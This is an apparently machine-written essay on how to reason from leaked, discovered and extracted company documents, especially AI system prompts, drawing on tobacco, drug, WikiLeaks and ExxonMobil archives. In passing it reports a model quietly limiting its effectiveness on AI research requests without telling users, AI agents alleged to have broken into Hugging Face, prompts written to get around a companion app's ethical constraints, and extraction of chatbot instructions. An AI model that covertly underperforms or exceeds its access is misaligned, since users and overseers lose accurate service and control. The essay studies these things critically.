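# Drawing valid conclusions about AI industry practice from leaked and extracted documents

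## Leaked and extracted documents and the claims built on them

AI companies publish little about how they set up their products, and much of what outsiders know comes from texts that the companies did not plan to release. These include internal emails, staff messages and policy drafts, as well as system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployed language model receives before the user's first message and that users normally never see. Journalists quote such texts as proof of what a company does, and state attorneys general file them in court. But the texts can be incomplete, of doubtful origin or open to more than one reading, as historians and lawyers found decades earlier in the archives of tobacco and pharmaceutical companies.

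Even a genuine system prompt can mislead readers about a product, because it is only one of the things that shape the product's answers.

### How a company configures a chatbot

A chatbot is built on a model, a program that engineers train on a very large body of text and then train further to answer in preferred ways. This training determines most of what the model knows and much of how it behaves, but it produces no list of rules that an outsider could read.

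The company then writes the system prompt. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the system prompts of 88 commercial products, calls it the primary mechanism by which developers turn a general-purpose model into a specific product. The prompt sets the persona, the range of topics and the limits. In *System prompts*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, describes a more modest role, saying that the prompt supplies current information, for instance about the company's own products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually.

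Many products also give the model tools, which are outside programs such as web search or a code interpreter. The model uses descriptions called tool definitions to determine when and how to call each tool.

Filters are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model or the answer after it leaves. They work independently of the model (*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, 2026), so a company can change them without changing the model. Anthropic runs such checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

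Routing is the choice of which model handles a request. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes routers that choose before any model has produced output and routers that choose after judging a first answer. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) lists other ways the model behind a single product name can change, including a version label that the provider points at newer models over time and a fallback for when the intended model is down. Filters can trigger routing on Fable 5. When a check flags a request, such as one about building malware, the system reruns it on a model from Anthropic's Opus line, shows a notice, and stays with Opus until the user switches back.

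A product's deployment configuration is everything that shapes its answers: training, system prompt, tool definitions, filters and routing. These layers are hard to tell apart from outside. A developer whose request fails on Fable 5 gets the stop reason "refusal" whether a filter blocked the request or the model declined it, and Anthropic points developers to a separate field to learn which filter blocked it. Sometimes a user who gets a weak answer has no sign that a safeguard caused it. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic covertly limited its usefulness for AI research, Fortune (2026) reported. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. It said the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry,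 Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

### How company texts become public

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents that they would never publish, because each side must give the other relevant documents in a stage called discovery. In October 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to give internal Slack messages and emails to the news publishers and authors suing it for copyright infringement. Some of the messages concerned the deletion of material from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books. OpenAI had claimed the documents were confidential, but the judge rejected the claim for most of them because they did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). New Mexico's attorney general, who is suing Meta over harm to children on its platforms,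 also used discovery to obtain staff emails and messages about AI chatbots. These became public in January 2026, when Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them.

Provenance, the record of where a document came from and whose hands it passed through, is strong in such cases because the company itself hands over the documents. But the documents can still be incomplete. New Mexico complained in two motions that Meta had refused to produce all its chatbot records, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. The state attached emails in which Meta's lawyers called the records irrelevant and beyond the scope of an earlier court order. People also don't write everything down. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to discuss his diary in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, but a diary "records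 what someone chooses to write down", according to Axios' *Musk-OpenAI case shows chatbot evidence risk* (2026).

Insiders may also speak out or pass on documents. New Mexico sought testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who said the company's legal team had interfered with internal research on youth safety. Whistleblowers can explain what a memo meant to the people who wrote it, but they also choose which memos to bring. A leaked document is an internal company document made public without the company's consent. Lin and colleagues cite a notorious example, the Meta guidelines that allowed chatbot personas to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

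Companies sometimes publish internal material by mistake. In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model. Days later it exposed around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, quotes the company attributing the code leak to "a release packaging issue caused by human error".

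That second accident also shows what outsiders can learn by reading shipped software. A program that customers install on their own machines can contain the instructions it gives a model. Vendors usually scramble the code first, but *Inside Claude Code* explains that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code shipped with a source map, a file that lets a reader undo the scrambling. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) lists system prompts among the leaked contents.

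Outsiders can also get a running chatbot to state its own instructions. The term "extracted prompt" covers text from either the running model or the shipped software, but the two sources differ in reliability. A software file contains the words the developers typed, whereas a model generates its reply afresh and may confabulate, inventing plausible text and presenting it as its real instructions. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) study 407 system prompts, most of them extracted or reconstructed by outsiders, and warn that such texts may be partial or modified.

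A company can also publish its system prompts itself. ITPro reported that Anthropic announced in August 2024, through its head of developer relations, Alex Albert, that it would do so. For its current models, however, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses in chats with web search, and its prompt updates do not apply to the API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software.

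### What people conclude from one line

Suppose a text appears online as the system prompt of a shop's assistant, and one line reads "Do not mention X", where X is a rival shop. The line is invented, but similar ones exist. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, found one in WhatsApp's help pages. A reader of the shop's prompt may conclude that AI companies hide competitors from customers. That conclusion depends on six claims, any of which can be false even if the other five are true.

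The text is *genuine* if the company wrote these words as instructions for this product. A hoaxer could have invented the line, or the model could have confabulated it. Even a fake line could accurately describe a real practice, if this company and others had deliberately and successfully trained their assistants to keep quiet about X.

It is *complete* if nothing is missing that would change how one reads the line. If the original went on "unless the customer asks about X by name" and those words were missing from the copy, the reader would have the rule wrong, even though the remaining text is authentic, the company used the prompt, the assistant stopped volunteering X, the motive was commercial and competitors do the same.

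An instruction is *in force* if the company applies it in a given product, to given users, at a given time. A company may write an instruction, see it work in a trial, and drop it before launch. No customer would then have talked to an assistant with that instruction, even if the text is authentic and the motive for writing it is clear. The leaked Claude Code files included feature flags, or switches, for functions that had not been released, so an authentic passage from them could describe something that nobody outside Anthropic had used.

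The line *changed behaviour* if the assistant would answer differently without it. It has no effect if the model learned nothing about X in training, or if a filter removes the name from every reply. Questioning the assistant is misleading in these cases, because someone who finds that it never mentions X will take this as confirmation that the line changed its behaviour.

The line *shows intent* if the people responsible adopted it for the purpose the reader supposes, here to keep customers away from a competitor. But an engineer may have added it after the assistant quoted wrong prices for X, or lawyers may have asked for it after a trademark dispute. Internal messages narrow the possibilities but don't always settle them. One Meta employee in the New Mexico papers wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". This is the employee's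 account of what managers said about a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, so it is secondhand evidence of what he decided. Meta responded that the state was "cherry picking documents", according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

Finally, the line is *typical* if other companies commonly do the same. Lin and colleagues found at least one instruction that works against users in roughly 40% of the 88 products they studied, but that figure covers every sort of problematic instruction, across eight dimensions from privacy to manipulation. The share of products with any one sort, such as silence about a rival, can be no higher and is probably much lower. Companies also differ widely, with some averaging more than 60 protective instructions per product and others fewer than five. The prompts that outsiders can study may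 also differ systematically from those that stay hidden, a problem known as selection bias.

Each of these claims may be quite likely, and the conclusion still shaky. Give the text a 90% chance of being genuine. If it is genuine, give it a 90% chance of being complete; if it is both, a 90% chance of having been in force; and so on to the end. The chance that everything holds is the product of these conditional probabilities:

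P(all six) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the claims are not independent, because each 90% already assumes the earlier claims are true. The product is 81% after two claims, 73% after three, 66% after four, 59% after five and 53% after six. The remaining 47% is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance that the whole story is false. Being 90% sure of all six requires being about 98.3% sure of each.

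The 90% figure is only an illustration, and in real cases the claims differ more in how certain they are. When Anthropic confirmed the Claude Code leak, it removed nearly all doubt that the code was genuine but left open whether any particular feature was live. If five of the claims were 99% likely and one was 50% likely, the chance that all six were true would be about 48%, and checking the five strong claims further would hardly change it. A narrower conclusion depends on fewer claims. For example, the conclusion that the company wrote the line requires only that the text is genuine, so at the illustrative figure it would still be 90% likely.

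### Values or settings

People who agree on the facts about a leaked prompt may still disagree about what kind of text it is. Many treat it as evidence of a company's unadvertised values. This reading has some force, because a company writes these instructions for a model and not for the public, so they may reveal more than its policies do. Lin and colleagues lend it support, although they ask whether a prompt serves users, not what its writers believe. They label each instruction as protecting users or working against them, and their collection includes one that forbids a model ever to say it is an AI and another that tells it to change the subject without being asked. They argue that developers sometimes deliberately put engagement above safety. They also cite a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison after finding that the two had written system prompts to get around the ethical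 constraints of an AI companion app.

Patsakis and colleagues argue that a system prompt resembles a configuration file, in which engineers record a program's settings. Most of the words in the prompts they studied deal with tools, and the sternest wording, such as capitals and "never", appears far more often in rules about tool use and file handling than in bans on harmful content. On this view, "Do not mention X" is a setting, and readers still have to find out the reason for it.

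Part of the disagreement comes from what is counted. Patsakis and colleagues measure shares of words and of rule-lines, so a prompt with thousands of words about tools still counts as mostly about tools even if one sentence in it harms users. Lin and colleagues count instructions, so that one sentence is enough to put the product among their 40%. Patsakis and colleagues grant that a single sentence can carry decisive weight, and a configuration setting can serve the company at the customer's expense as well as a statement of values can. The deeper disagreement is about intent, which is needed to read a prompt as evidence of a company's values but left open when it is read as configuration. The two readings also differ on a line that had no effect. To someone looking for values, a failed attempt to hide X is still an attempt. To someone reading the prompt as configuration, it is a setting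 that does nothing, and Patsakis and colleagues write that whether the differences they measured between prompts change the behaviour of deployed models "remains open".

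## Which company documents reach the public and which do not

The last of the six claims, that a practice is typical of an industry, is hard to judge from documents that became public for a particular reason, usually a lawsuit. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, searched medical databases up to April 2011 for health studies that used internal company documents, and found 361. Litigation supplied the documents for 97% of these studies, and companies cooperated with the researchers in about 2%. Tobacco companies were the subject of 325 studies and drug companies of 20, and fewer than 20 studies dealt with any other industry. The difference between tobacco and drug companies mostly reflects a legal settlement that forced cigarette makers to open their files, so it is not a measure of how often each industry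 misbehaved.

### How the archives arose

The first tobacco papers came from insiders. In 1994 someone leaked confidential documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who deposited them in the university's library. According to *The move to open*, a medical librarian's account of the period, the tobacco companies sued the university and lost. In the same year whistleblowers and the US Congress released 1,384 documents from the British American Tobacco group (BAT), to which Brown & Williamson belonged.

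A lawsuit brought out a second, far larger set of documents. According to UCSF Library's *Project History*, Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued seven tobacco manufacturers in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, and pressed for internal records harder than other states did. The parties settled in May 1998. Humphrey insisted on publication, so the companies had to open two document depositories to the public for ten years. An independent firm ran the one in Minneapolis, and BAT ran the other, near Guildford in England.

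Under a second settlement, reached in November 1998 between the four largest American manufacturers and 46 states, the American companies put most of their documents online. The UCSF library built a searchable archive from these and later releases. The archive holds more than 14 million documents, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. Researchers still use it. The bibliography of the ANR Foundation, an American non-smokers' rights group, lists an April 2026 study of how Ploom, Pax and Juul tried to place nicotine and cannabis products in popular media.

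Drug-company papers became public in smaller batches through separate lawsuits. David Franklin, a former employee of the drug maker Parke-Davis, sued in 1996 over the company's promotion of the epilepsy drug gabapentin for unapproved uses. Papers from that case and later gabapentin suits went into UCSF's Drug Industry Document Archive, and researchers used some of them to compare the company's trial plans with its published results. In 2021 UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a larger archive of documents from lawsuits over opioid painkillers. In some of the opioid settlements, the states negotiated terms that required companies to hand over papers for publication.

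The two industries' documents also differ in type. Nine of the 20 drug-company studies that Wieland and colleagues found used numerical data from the company's own research, compared with 61 of the 325 tobacco studies. The tobacco studies relied far more on memos and letters.

Technology companies have faced no settlement like Minnesota's, and one person selected their best-known leaked documents. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages from the company's internal network before leaving in 2021, and passed them to the Wall Street Journal, the US securities regulator and Congress. Haugen's lawyers redacted the copies for Congress, hiding the names of many employees, and a group of news organisations obtained these redacted versions, known as the Facebook Papers. Each outlet then chose what to print, and slides about Instagram and teenage girls drew much of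 the attention. Readers of those stories see only material that Haugen thought worth copying, the lawyers left in and editors found newsworthy.

More recent Meta documents come from lawsuits such as New Mexico's, where the attorney general's staff pick the exhibits. Leaks seem to matter more where no central archive exists. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, a January 2025 review of 18 papers on chemical companies, found that 15 used litigation material and seven used leaked memos.

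### Where documents drop out

Staff settle some decisions in person or by phone and never write them down. Even a full set of memos tends to document a company's actions better than their results. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration once commissioned a report on less harmful tobacco products from the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, and tobacco companies gave presentations to the committee that wrote it. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* describes extensive coordination among the companies' scientists, lawyers and executives, but notes that the written record alone cannot establish that their presentations changed the outcome.

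Companies then discard much of what staff write. Most of this is routine, but some isn't. Researchers found evidence that BAT's Canadian affiliate destroyed or moved research documents in the early 1990s. They were able to read 60 of them because copies survived at Guildford. The contents could have exposed the parent company to lawsuits or embarrassment. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a history of the industry's joint lobbying bodies based on about 1,000 documents, treats its findings as a conservative account for this reason.

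Legal discovery produces documents only from companies that are sued, and only on subjects the plaintiffs ask about. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*, a study of BAT's lobbying over second-hand smoke, had few papers from BAT's Chinese subsidiary because the subsidiary was not a defendant in the lawsuits. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* reports that a search through thousands of documents in the UCSF archive found only a few relevant to Japan Tobacco's activities in China. Archives also become outdated. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, which examines Philip Morris papers, found detailed work on addiction only up to 2006 and notes that the company's view may have changed since. In each case, readers can infer little about the company from a gap in the archive, because nobody had asked for the papers that would fill it.

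Legal privilege also lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, and the company first decides what qualifies. In the Minnesota case, the tobacco companies claimed privilege over about 230,000 documents. A special master appointed by the court to check the claims rejected 17% of them.

LeGresley and Lee (2017), in *Analysis of British American Tobacco's questionable use of privilege*, counted 70,519 later privilege claims by BAT at Guildford and tried to check them. They could not read the withheld documents, and BAT had removed the log of its privilege claims that early visitors could consult. A company representative twice denied that the log had ever existed, until the researchers produced internal BAT documents that mentioned it.

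LeGresley and Lee looked for documents that British American Tobacco (BAT) had refused to one visitor but given to another, because the second visitor's copy showed what the company had withheld from the first. They found 18 by comparing the request forms of three research institutions. They then searched by Bates number, the identifier that lawyers stamp on each page during discovery, and found 2,575 cases, of which they read every hundredth, 26 in all. Another 19 documents matched withheld ones in substance but had different numbers. Of these 63 documents, they judged 21 to be privileged, 11 to be possibly privileged, and 31 (49%) to have no apparent basis for protection. One of the 31 was a lawyer's letter about practical matters such as travel plans.

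The 49% probably overstates the share of bad claims among all 70,519, because the sample contains only documents that BAT had released to somebody else, and claims that the company upheld every time are likely to be stronger. The special master's 17% comes from a much wider review, but it covers several companies, and they made those claims while a court was checking them. Applied to Guildford, 17% would mean about 12,000 wrongly withheld documents and 49% about 35,000. LeGresley and Lee present their sample as a partial view that shows the need for a formal review.

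Privilege also affects how staff write. In 1988 a lawyer advised a BAT scientist that contact between companies' scientists about Buerger's disease, a rare circulatory illness that almost exclusively affects tobacco users, "should be routed through the lawyers". Internal memos on the subject, the lawyer added, should be headed "Privileged and Confidential". Reviewers at Guildford later withheld some documents because of such headings, regardless of their content. Documents on subjects that worried the company are therefore the most likely to be withheld, so the remaining papers may make it look better than it was.

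Documents not withheld as privileged go to the other side in the lawsuit and usually no further, since the parties normally keep discovery material confidential. Lawyers make some of it public by attaching it to court filings, but judges can seal a filing or let a company black out passages. In England, an outsider may need a judge's permission even to see documents on the court's file. In *British American Tobacco (UK) Ltd & Ors*, Lord Justice Green considered one such application, for documents that tobacco companies and makers of cigarette paper had relied on in a court challenge to the health secretary. Minnesota's settlement was unusual because it opened the discovery files, including papers that neither side had shown a judge.

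### Public in name: the Guildford depository

A company ordered to publish documents can still obstruct access if it keeps them. BAT opened its Guildford depository in February 1999, almost a year after the Minneapolis depository opened, saying that it needed more time to look for privileged material. According to UCSF Library, Guildford admitted one organisation at a time, with at most six people, for six hours a day. Minneapolis took several groups at once and stayed open for twelve hours. Visitors to Guildford booked through BAT's lawyers, sometimes waited five months for a place, and then waited months for photocopies.

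Muggli, LeGresley and Hurt (2004), in *Big tobacco is watching*, used BAT documents from a later lawsuit to reconstruct what BAT did during these visits. BAT's law firm sent it reports on visitors' daily activities. The company tracked where visitors went in the building, apparently followed one visitor's database searches, and at least once noted a visitor's mobile phone use. BAT's chairman told a parliamentary committee in 2000 that putting the collection online would be "an extreme effort for absolutely no purpose whatsoever". According to the same documents, BAT was running numerous scanning projects of its own at the time. Muggli and colleagues concluded that BAT was in effect concealing papers it had agreed to make public. The three researchers worked in tobacco control and were not neutral, but much of their evidence came from BAT's own files.

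These conditions biased the sample available to the public. Visitors could order only a couple of thousand pages a week, so they took the ones that looked important for their subject. Several groups put their copies online, which together covered about 5% of the collection. Anyone who used those websites to study BAT was reading what earlier visitors had thought worth copying.

Researchers in London and San Francisco, later joined by the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, decided to remove that filter by copying everything. In November 2001 Glantz sent a team to request as many pages as it could without choosing between documents, and it requested about 120,000 in one week. The London group then requested the remaining files, filling in a form by hand for each of more than 41,000, and finished in February 2004. The consortium worked quietly until then for fear that BAT would interfere, and put the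 collection online that October. BAT still withheld the documents it called privileged, and 181 files had gone missing without explanation. That is fewer than one file in 200, but the gap could still matter a lot if the losses weren't random.

### Indexes and search terms

Researchers also miss published documents because their searches don't find them. The index at the Minneapolis depository listed each document under its exact title, including spelling mistakes. According to a guide to the depository that two researchers published in 2000, a search of the Philip Morris papers for "cigarette" found 70,284 documents, "cigarettes" found 32,595 others, and "cigarets" found 821 more. Over 125 other words in the index, including "ciagerette" and "cicaret", could also lead to documents on the subject. Online users could search for every word starting with "ciga", but this would still have missed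 more than 20 of those words. Some documents had no title, and researchers could find them only by the names of the people who wrote or received them. The companies had a separate internal index, presumably a better one, which tobacco researchers had failed to obtain.

A good index would still not help with words that staff chose to obscure their meaning. *British American Tobacco and the "insidious impact of illicit trade" in cigarettes* traced smuggling in Africa through Guildford's files by looking for euphemisms such as "transit", "duty not paid" and "general trade", which earlier researchers had learned to recognise. Guildford indexed whole files, not single documents, so the first searches, between 1999 and 2001, led to two key files. Once the consortium's copies were online, the researchers could search the full text of every document. Someone who had searched for "smuggling" at Guildford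 and found nothing might have reported that BAT never discussed it.

After the search, researchers make the final selection by hand. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, a study of tobacco lobbying against a World Health Organization treaty, began with over 4,500 documents. Its researchers judged 1,366 relevant and based the paper on 119, of which 84 came from BAT and only two from Brown & Williamson. The study of smoke-free housing started with 3,000 documents and examined 300. Such cuts are unavoidable, but readers can't judge them unless the researchers explain how they made them.

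### How researchers reported their searches

In 2005, one of the five most published researchers in the field reviewed the 173 papers in Medline, a database of medical journals, that had cited tobacco industry documents between 1995 and 2004. The documents were the main source for 110 of the papers. The other 63 had a different purpose, such as reporting a survey, and usually cited one or two documents in passing.

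The papers that relied on documents gave more information about finding them than about interpreting them. About 80% described the search at least partly, half described the analysis, and only a third mentioned any limitations. This suggested to the reviewer that authors considered finding the documents the hard part. Reporting improved as researchers gained experience, and later papers more often combined the documents with other sources.

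The papers that cited documents in passing caused more concern. Just over half used one or two quotations to support a sweeping claim about "the industry". Just under half cited a document as evidence of one event at a particular place and time. A quarter treated an internal document as the same kind of evidence as a published study.

The reviewer advised authors to include a methods section that describes their sources, searches and analysis separately, and to read each document within the series in which the company produced it. The reviewer also wanted authors to acknowledge that they are constructing an interpretation, not neutrally reporting what the documents contain. The review measured what papers reported, not how carefully the researchers had worked, and one person did the coding. Other experienced researchers welcomed the call for openness but doubted that the field was ready for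 a single standard, because historians, lawyers and epidemiologists use the same documents in different ways.

### How selection inflates a share

Sweeping statements about a company based on an archive of its documents can mislead, partly because some documents are more likely than others to reach the archive. Suppose a company holds 100,000 memos, of which 1,000, or 1%, are incriminating. If each routine memo has a 1% chance of reaching the archive and each incriminating memo has a 10% chance, the archive would receive, on average, 990 routine memos and 100 incriminating ones. Incriminating memos would then make up 9.2% of the archive, about nine times their share in the company.

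In general, if p is the share of incriminating memos in the company, and r is how many times likelier they are than routine ones to come out, then:

share in the archive = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and r = 10, this gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99) = 0.092, as before. The size of the distortion depends on the starting value p, and its direction depends on r.

| Share in the company | Share in the archive if incriminating memos are ten times likelier to come out | Share in the archive if they are half as likely to come out |
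|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 53% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 81% | 18% |

A company where one memo in ten is incriminating would thus look, from its archive, like one where most are. If its lawyers withheld half of the incriminating memos and released all the others, such memos would appear about half as common as they are.

Real archives combine both tendencies, and the ratios for successive filters multiply. If the plaintiffs' requests make an incriminating memo 40 times as likely as a routine one to enter the collection, and destruction and privilege each halve that ratio, the overall ratio is 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10. Nobody knows these ratios for an actual company. When half of an archive is incriminating, the share in the company could have been 50%, if the filters were neutral, or about 9%, if the overall ratio was 10. A researcher cannot tell which from the archive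 alone.

Some conclusions don't depend on r. The archive contains 100 incriminating memos, so the company had at least 100. Comparisons between two periods or two companies can also be valid when r is unknown. Selection multiplies the odds of an incriminating memo by r, so r cancels out when one compares the odds for two sets of papers that went through the same filters. The filters often differ, for example when only one of the companies ran its own depository.

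### Estimating what is missing

Leaked documents sometimes contain clues to how many are missing. In November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing more than 250,000 cables that US embassies had sent to the State Department. The total number of cables was secret, but Gill and Spirling (2015), in *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure*, used the cables' serial numbers to estimate what share had leaked. Each embassy numbered its cables in order, starting again every year.

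Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after the Allied effort in the Second World War to estimate tank production from serial numbers. Suppose 50 cables from one embassy in one year have leaked, and the highest number among them is 980. The true total must be at least 980, and is probably a little higher, since the very last cable is unlikely to be among the 50. The usual correction adds roughly the average gap between the numbers that did leak. If k is how many leaked and m is the highest number, then:

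estimated total = m + m/k − 1 = 980 + 19.6 − 1 ≈ 999

The 50 cables would then be about 5% of the embassy's output for that year. Gill and Spirling tried three estimators of this kind, which gave very similar results, and also a regression that accounted for when the embassies had sent the cables. Overall, they estimated that about 5% of cables had leaked, which implies a total of around five million, but the share varied considerably between embassies and years. A scholar who compares two embassies through the leaked cables may therefore be looking at a large part of one embassy's traffic and a very small part of the other's.

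The method assumes that every number in a series was equally likely to leak. This assumption can hold even when the leaked cables differ from the others in content. The soldier who copied them, then known as Private Manning, used a network that did not carry Top Secret material, so the set could not include the most sensitive cables, even if the leaked numbers were spread evenly across the series.

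Lawyers stamp Bates numbers in sequence on documents they have already gathered for a case, so a gap can reveal pages that a company has held back. But the numbers can't help anyone estimate how many memos the company shredded, or how many it kept in a department that the plaintiffs never asked about. For that, a researcher would need a number that the company assigned when someone wrote the document, such as a report number or a ticket number in a software team's task list.

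### Analysing a complete set

The other remedy is to define a set of documents in advance and analyse every one. A long dispute over ExxonMobil shows what this achieves. In 2015 the news organisation Inside Climate News used old internal papers to argue that Exxon's scientists had understood global warming while the company worked to spread doubt about it. ExxonMobil accused its critics of taking statements out of context. The company put the internal papers online, along with a ten-page list of its scientists' publications, and told people to read them and judge for themselves.

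*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared the company's internal documents with its public ones. The 187 documents included all 32 relevant internal files then public, the publications ExxonMobil had listed in its own defence, and its "advertorials", paid advertisements in The New York Times in the style of editorials. Supran and Oreskes coded each document for its position on whether climate change was real, human-caused, serious and solvable. After allowing for reasonable scientific doubt, they found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. They concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

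This answers much of the charge of cherry-picking, because the researchers counted the documents that helped the company as well as those that harmed it, and the company itself had selected a good part of the set. ExxonMobil objected, among other things, that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as a single speaker, although they were separate companies until they merged in 1999 and Mobil had placed most of the earlier advertorials. This objection is stronger against the claim that the same managers knew one thing and advertised another than against a claim about the merged company, which took over the records of both and went on advertising. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a formal criticism in the same journal, and Supran and Oreskes (2020) rejected it in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*.

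The set of documents described as "complete" also turned out to leave some out. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, analysed further documents and reported that these strengthened their earlier conclusion.

The 80% figure for internal documents is the weakest. The 32 documents were all the relevant files the public had, but journalists and campaigners had found most of them while looking for evidence of what Exxon knew. If a file that acknowledged climate change was twice as likely to become public as one that didn't, solving the formula above for p gives a share of 67% inside the company. If it was ten times as likely, the share was 29%. The contrast between the scientific papers and the advertorials doesn't depend on these files, because both had been public from the start. It shows that the company published one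 view in journals and a different one in newspapers. The internal files are needed only for the claim about what its staff said in private.

### Which AI documents will come next

Lawsuits filter AI companies' documents in the same way. The suits against OpenAI and Meta have so far revealed documents about copyright and children's safety. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had allowed the company's AI agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the case reaches discovery, the state will probably ask for records of safety tests, security warnings and the decisions behind them, but it will have little reason to ask how ChatGPT's instructions treat a rival's products.

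Because people sued AI companies over copyright, children and security breaches, a historian who reads these files may conclude that the companies thought mostly about those subjects. Companies that no one sues may leave as little behind as BAT's Chinese subsidiary did. Staff who have seen colleagues' messages appear in court may also write less down, which would make newer files thinner than older ones even if the companies' conduct had not changed.

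Companies also leave information out of the documents they publish voluntarily. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of its models in October 2026. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

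## Testing whether a leaked company document is authentic

Correcting for selection bias doesn't help if the documents are fake. Checking a document involves four questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Suppose a memo appears online under an AI company's letterhead, with a vice-president's name at the top. Readers need to know whether it came from that company at about the date shown on it, and whether anyone has since altered it, for example by adding a sentence. Even a real, unaltered memo can be a draft that managers rejected the next day. The vice-president may not have written it, since assistants and lawyers often write what goes out under a senior person's name. A former employee who remembers the memo can vouch for its origin, but may not notice that somebody has changed a figure in it.

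### How courts and archives check

US federal courts set a low standard for authenticating documents. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a document must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what they claim. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe the claim, and the jury then decides whether it is true. The usual evidence is testimony from a witness who knows the document. Details in the text can also count, such as a project name that only staff knew. A court may also accept a document at least 20 years old if it comes from a place where such a document would normally be and its condition raises no suspicion.

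Business records don't always need a witness in the courtroom. A custodian, the person responsible for a company's files, can certify in writing that staff made and kept a record in the ordinary course of business. Since 2017 a qualified person has also been able to certify an electronic copy, usually by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character changes the code. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but they don't rule out that someone falsified the earlier file.

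Documents a company produces in discovery start with a stronger presumption of authenticity than anonymous ones. The company's lawyers sign the response, its opponents can question custodians under oath, and a judge can punish tampering, whereas an anonymous document comes with nobody to question or punish. Many US courts therefore accept a company's own production as proof of authenticity when an opponent uses the document against it. The presumption is strongest for passages that hurt the company, because it has little reason to invent them, though it may have reason to edit or withhold incriminating memos.

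A reader can look up a page's Bates number and compare the page with the copy the company handed over. The number alone proves little, because anyone can type one on a forged page. The tobacco companies' own indexes for the Minnesota case cover about 27 million pages, according to a *Glossary* of the tobacco documents.

Archives judge authenticity by who has held a document, and a short, known chain of custody can be as good evidence as a lawsuit. Cummings and Pollay's *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* describes a 1954 memo about the cigarette makers' confidential public relations work. Pollay found it among the papers of John W. Hill, whose firm had devised the industry's strategy of keeping up a controversy over smoking. Only Hill and the archive had held the memo. Hill gave his papers to the Wisconsin State Historical Society after 1964, and the society kept them sealed until 1989.

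Metadata, the information stored about a file, such as its author, date and location, can help identify a draft or an author. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying a file can change its date, and the listed author may only be the person whose computer or template someone used. The tobacco companies created much of the metadata in the UCSF archive, and the library's staff have had to correct obvious errors such as wrong dates.

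Researchers can often learn more about a document's status by comparing copies. One search of that archive for a Philip Morris employee's surname and the word "menthol" returned 2,798 results, at least 647 of them duplicates. Researchers usually discard duplicates to save time, but a copy with handwritten notes may show who read a proposal and what they thought of it. The best evidence that a text was final is usually a later document in which staff treat it as settled.

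### The Brown & Williamson papers

The most important anonymous leak in tobacco research passed these tests, although at first almost nothing suggested it was authentic. On 12 May 1994, a box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz's office at UCSF. The return address was "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who promotes smoking to children. Philip Hilts, a New York Times reporter, and Henry Waxman, a member of Congress, received the same material.

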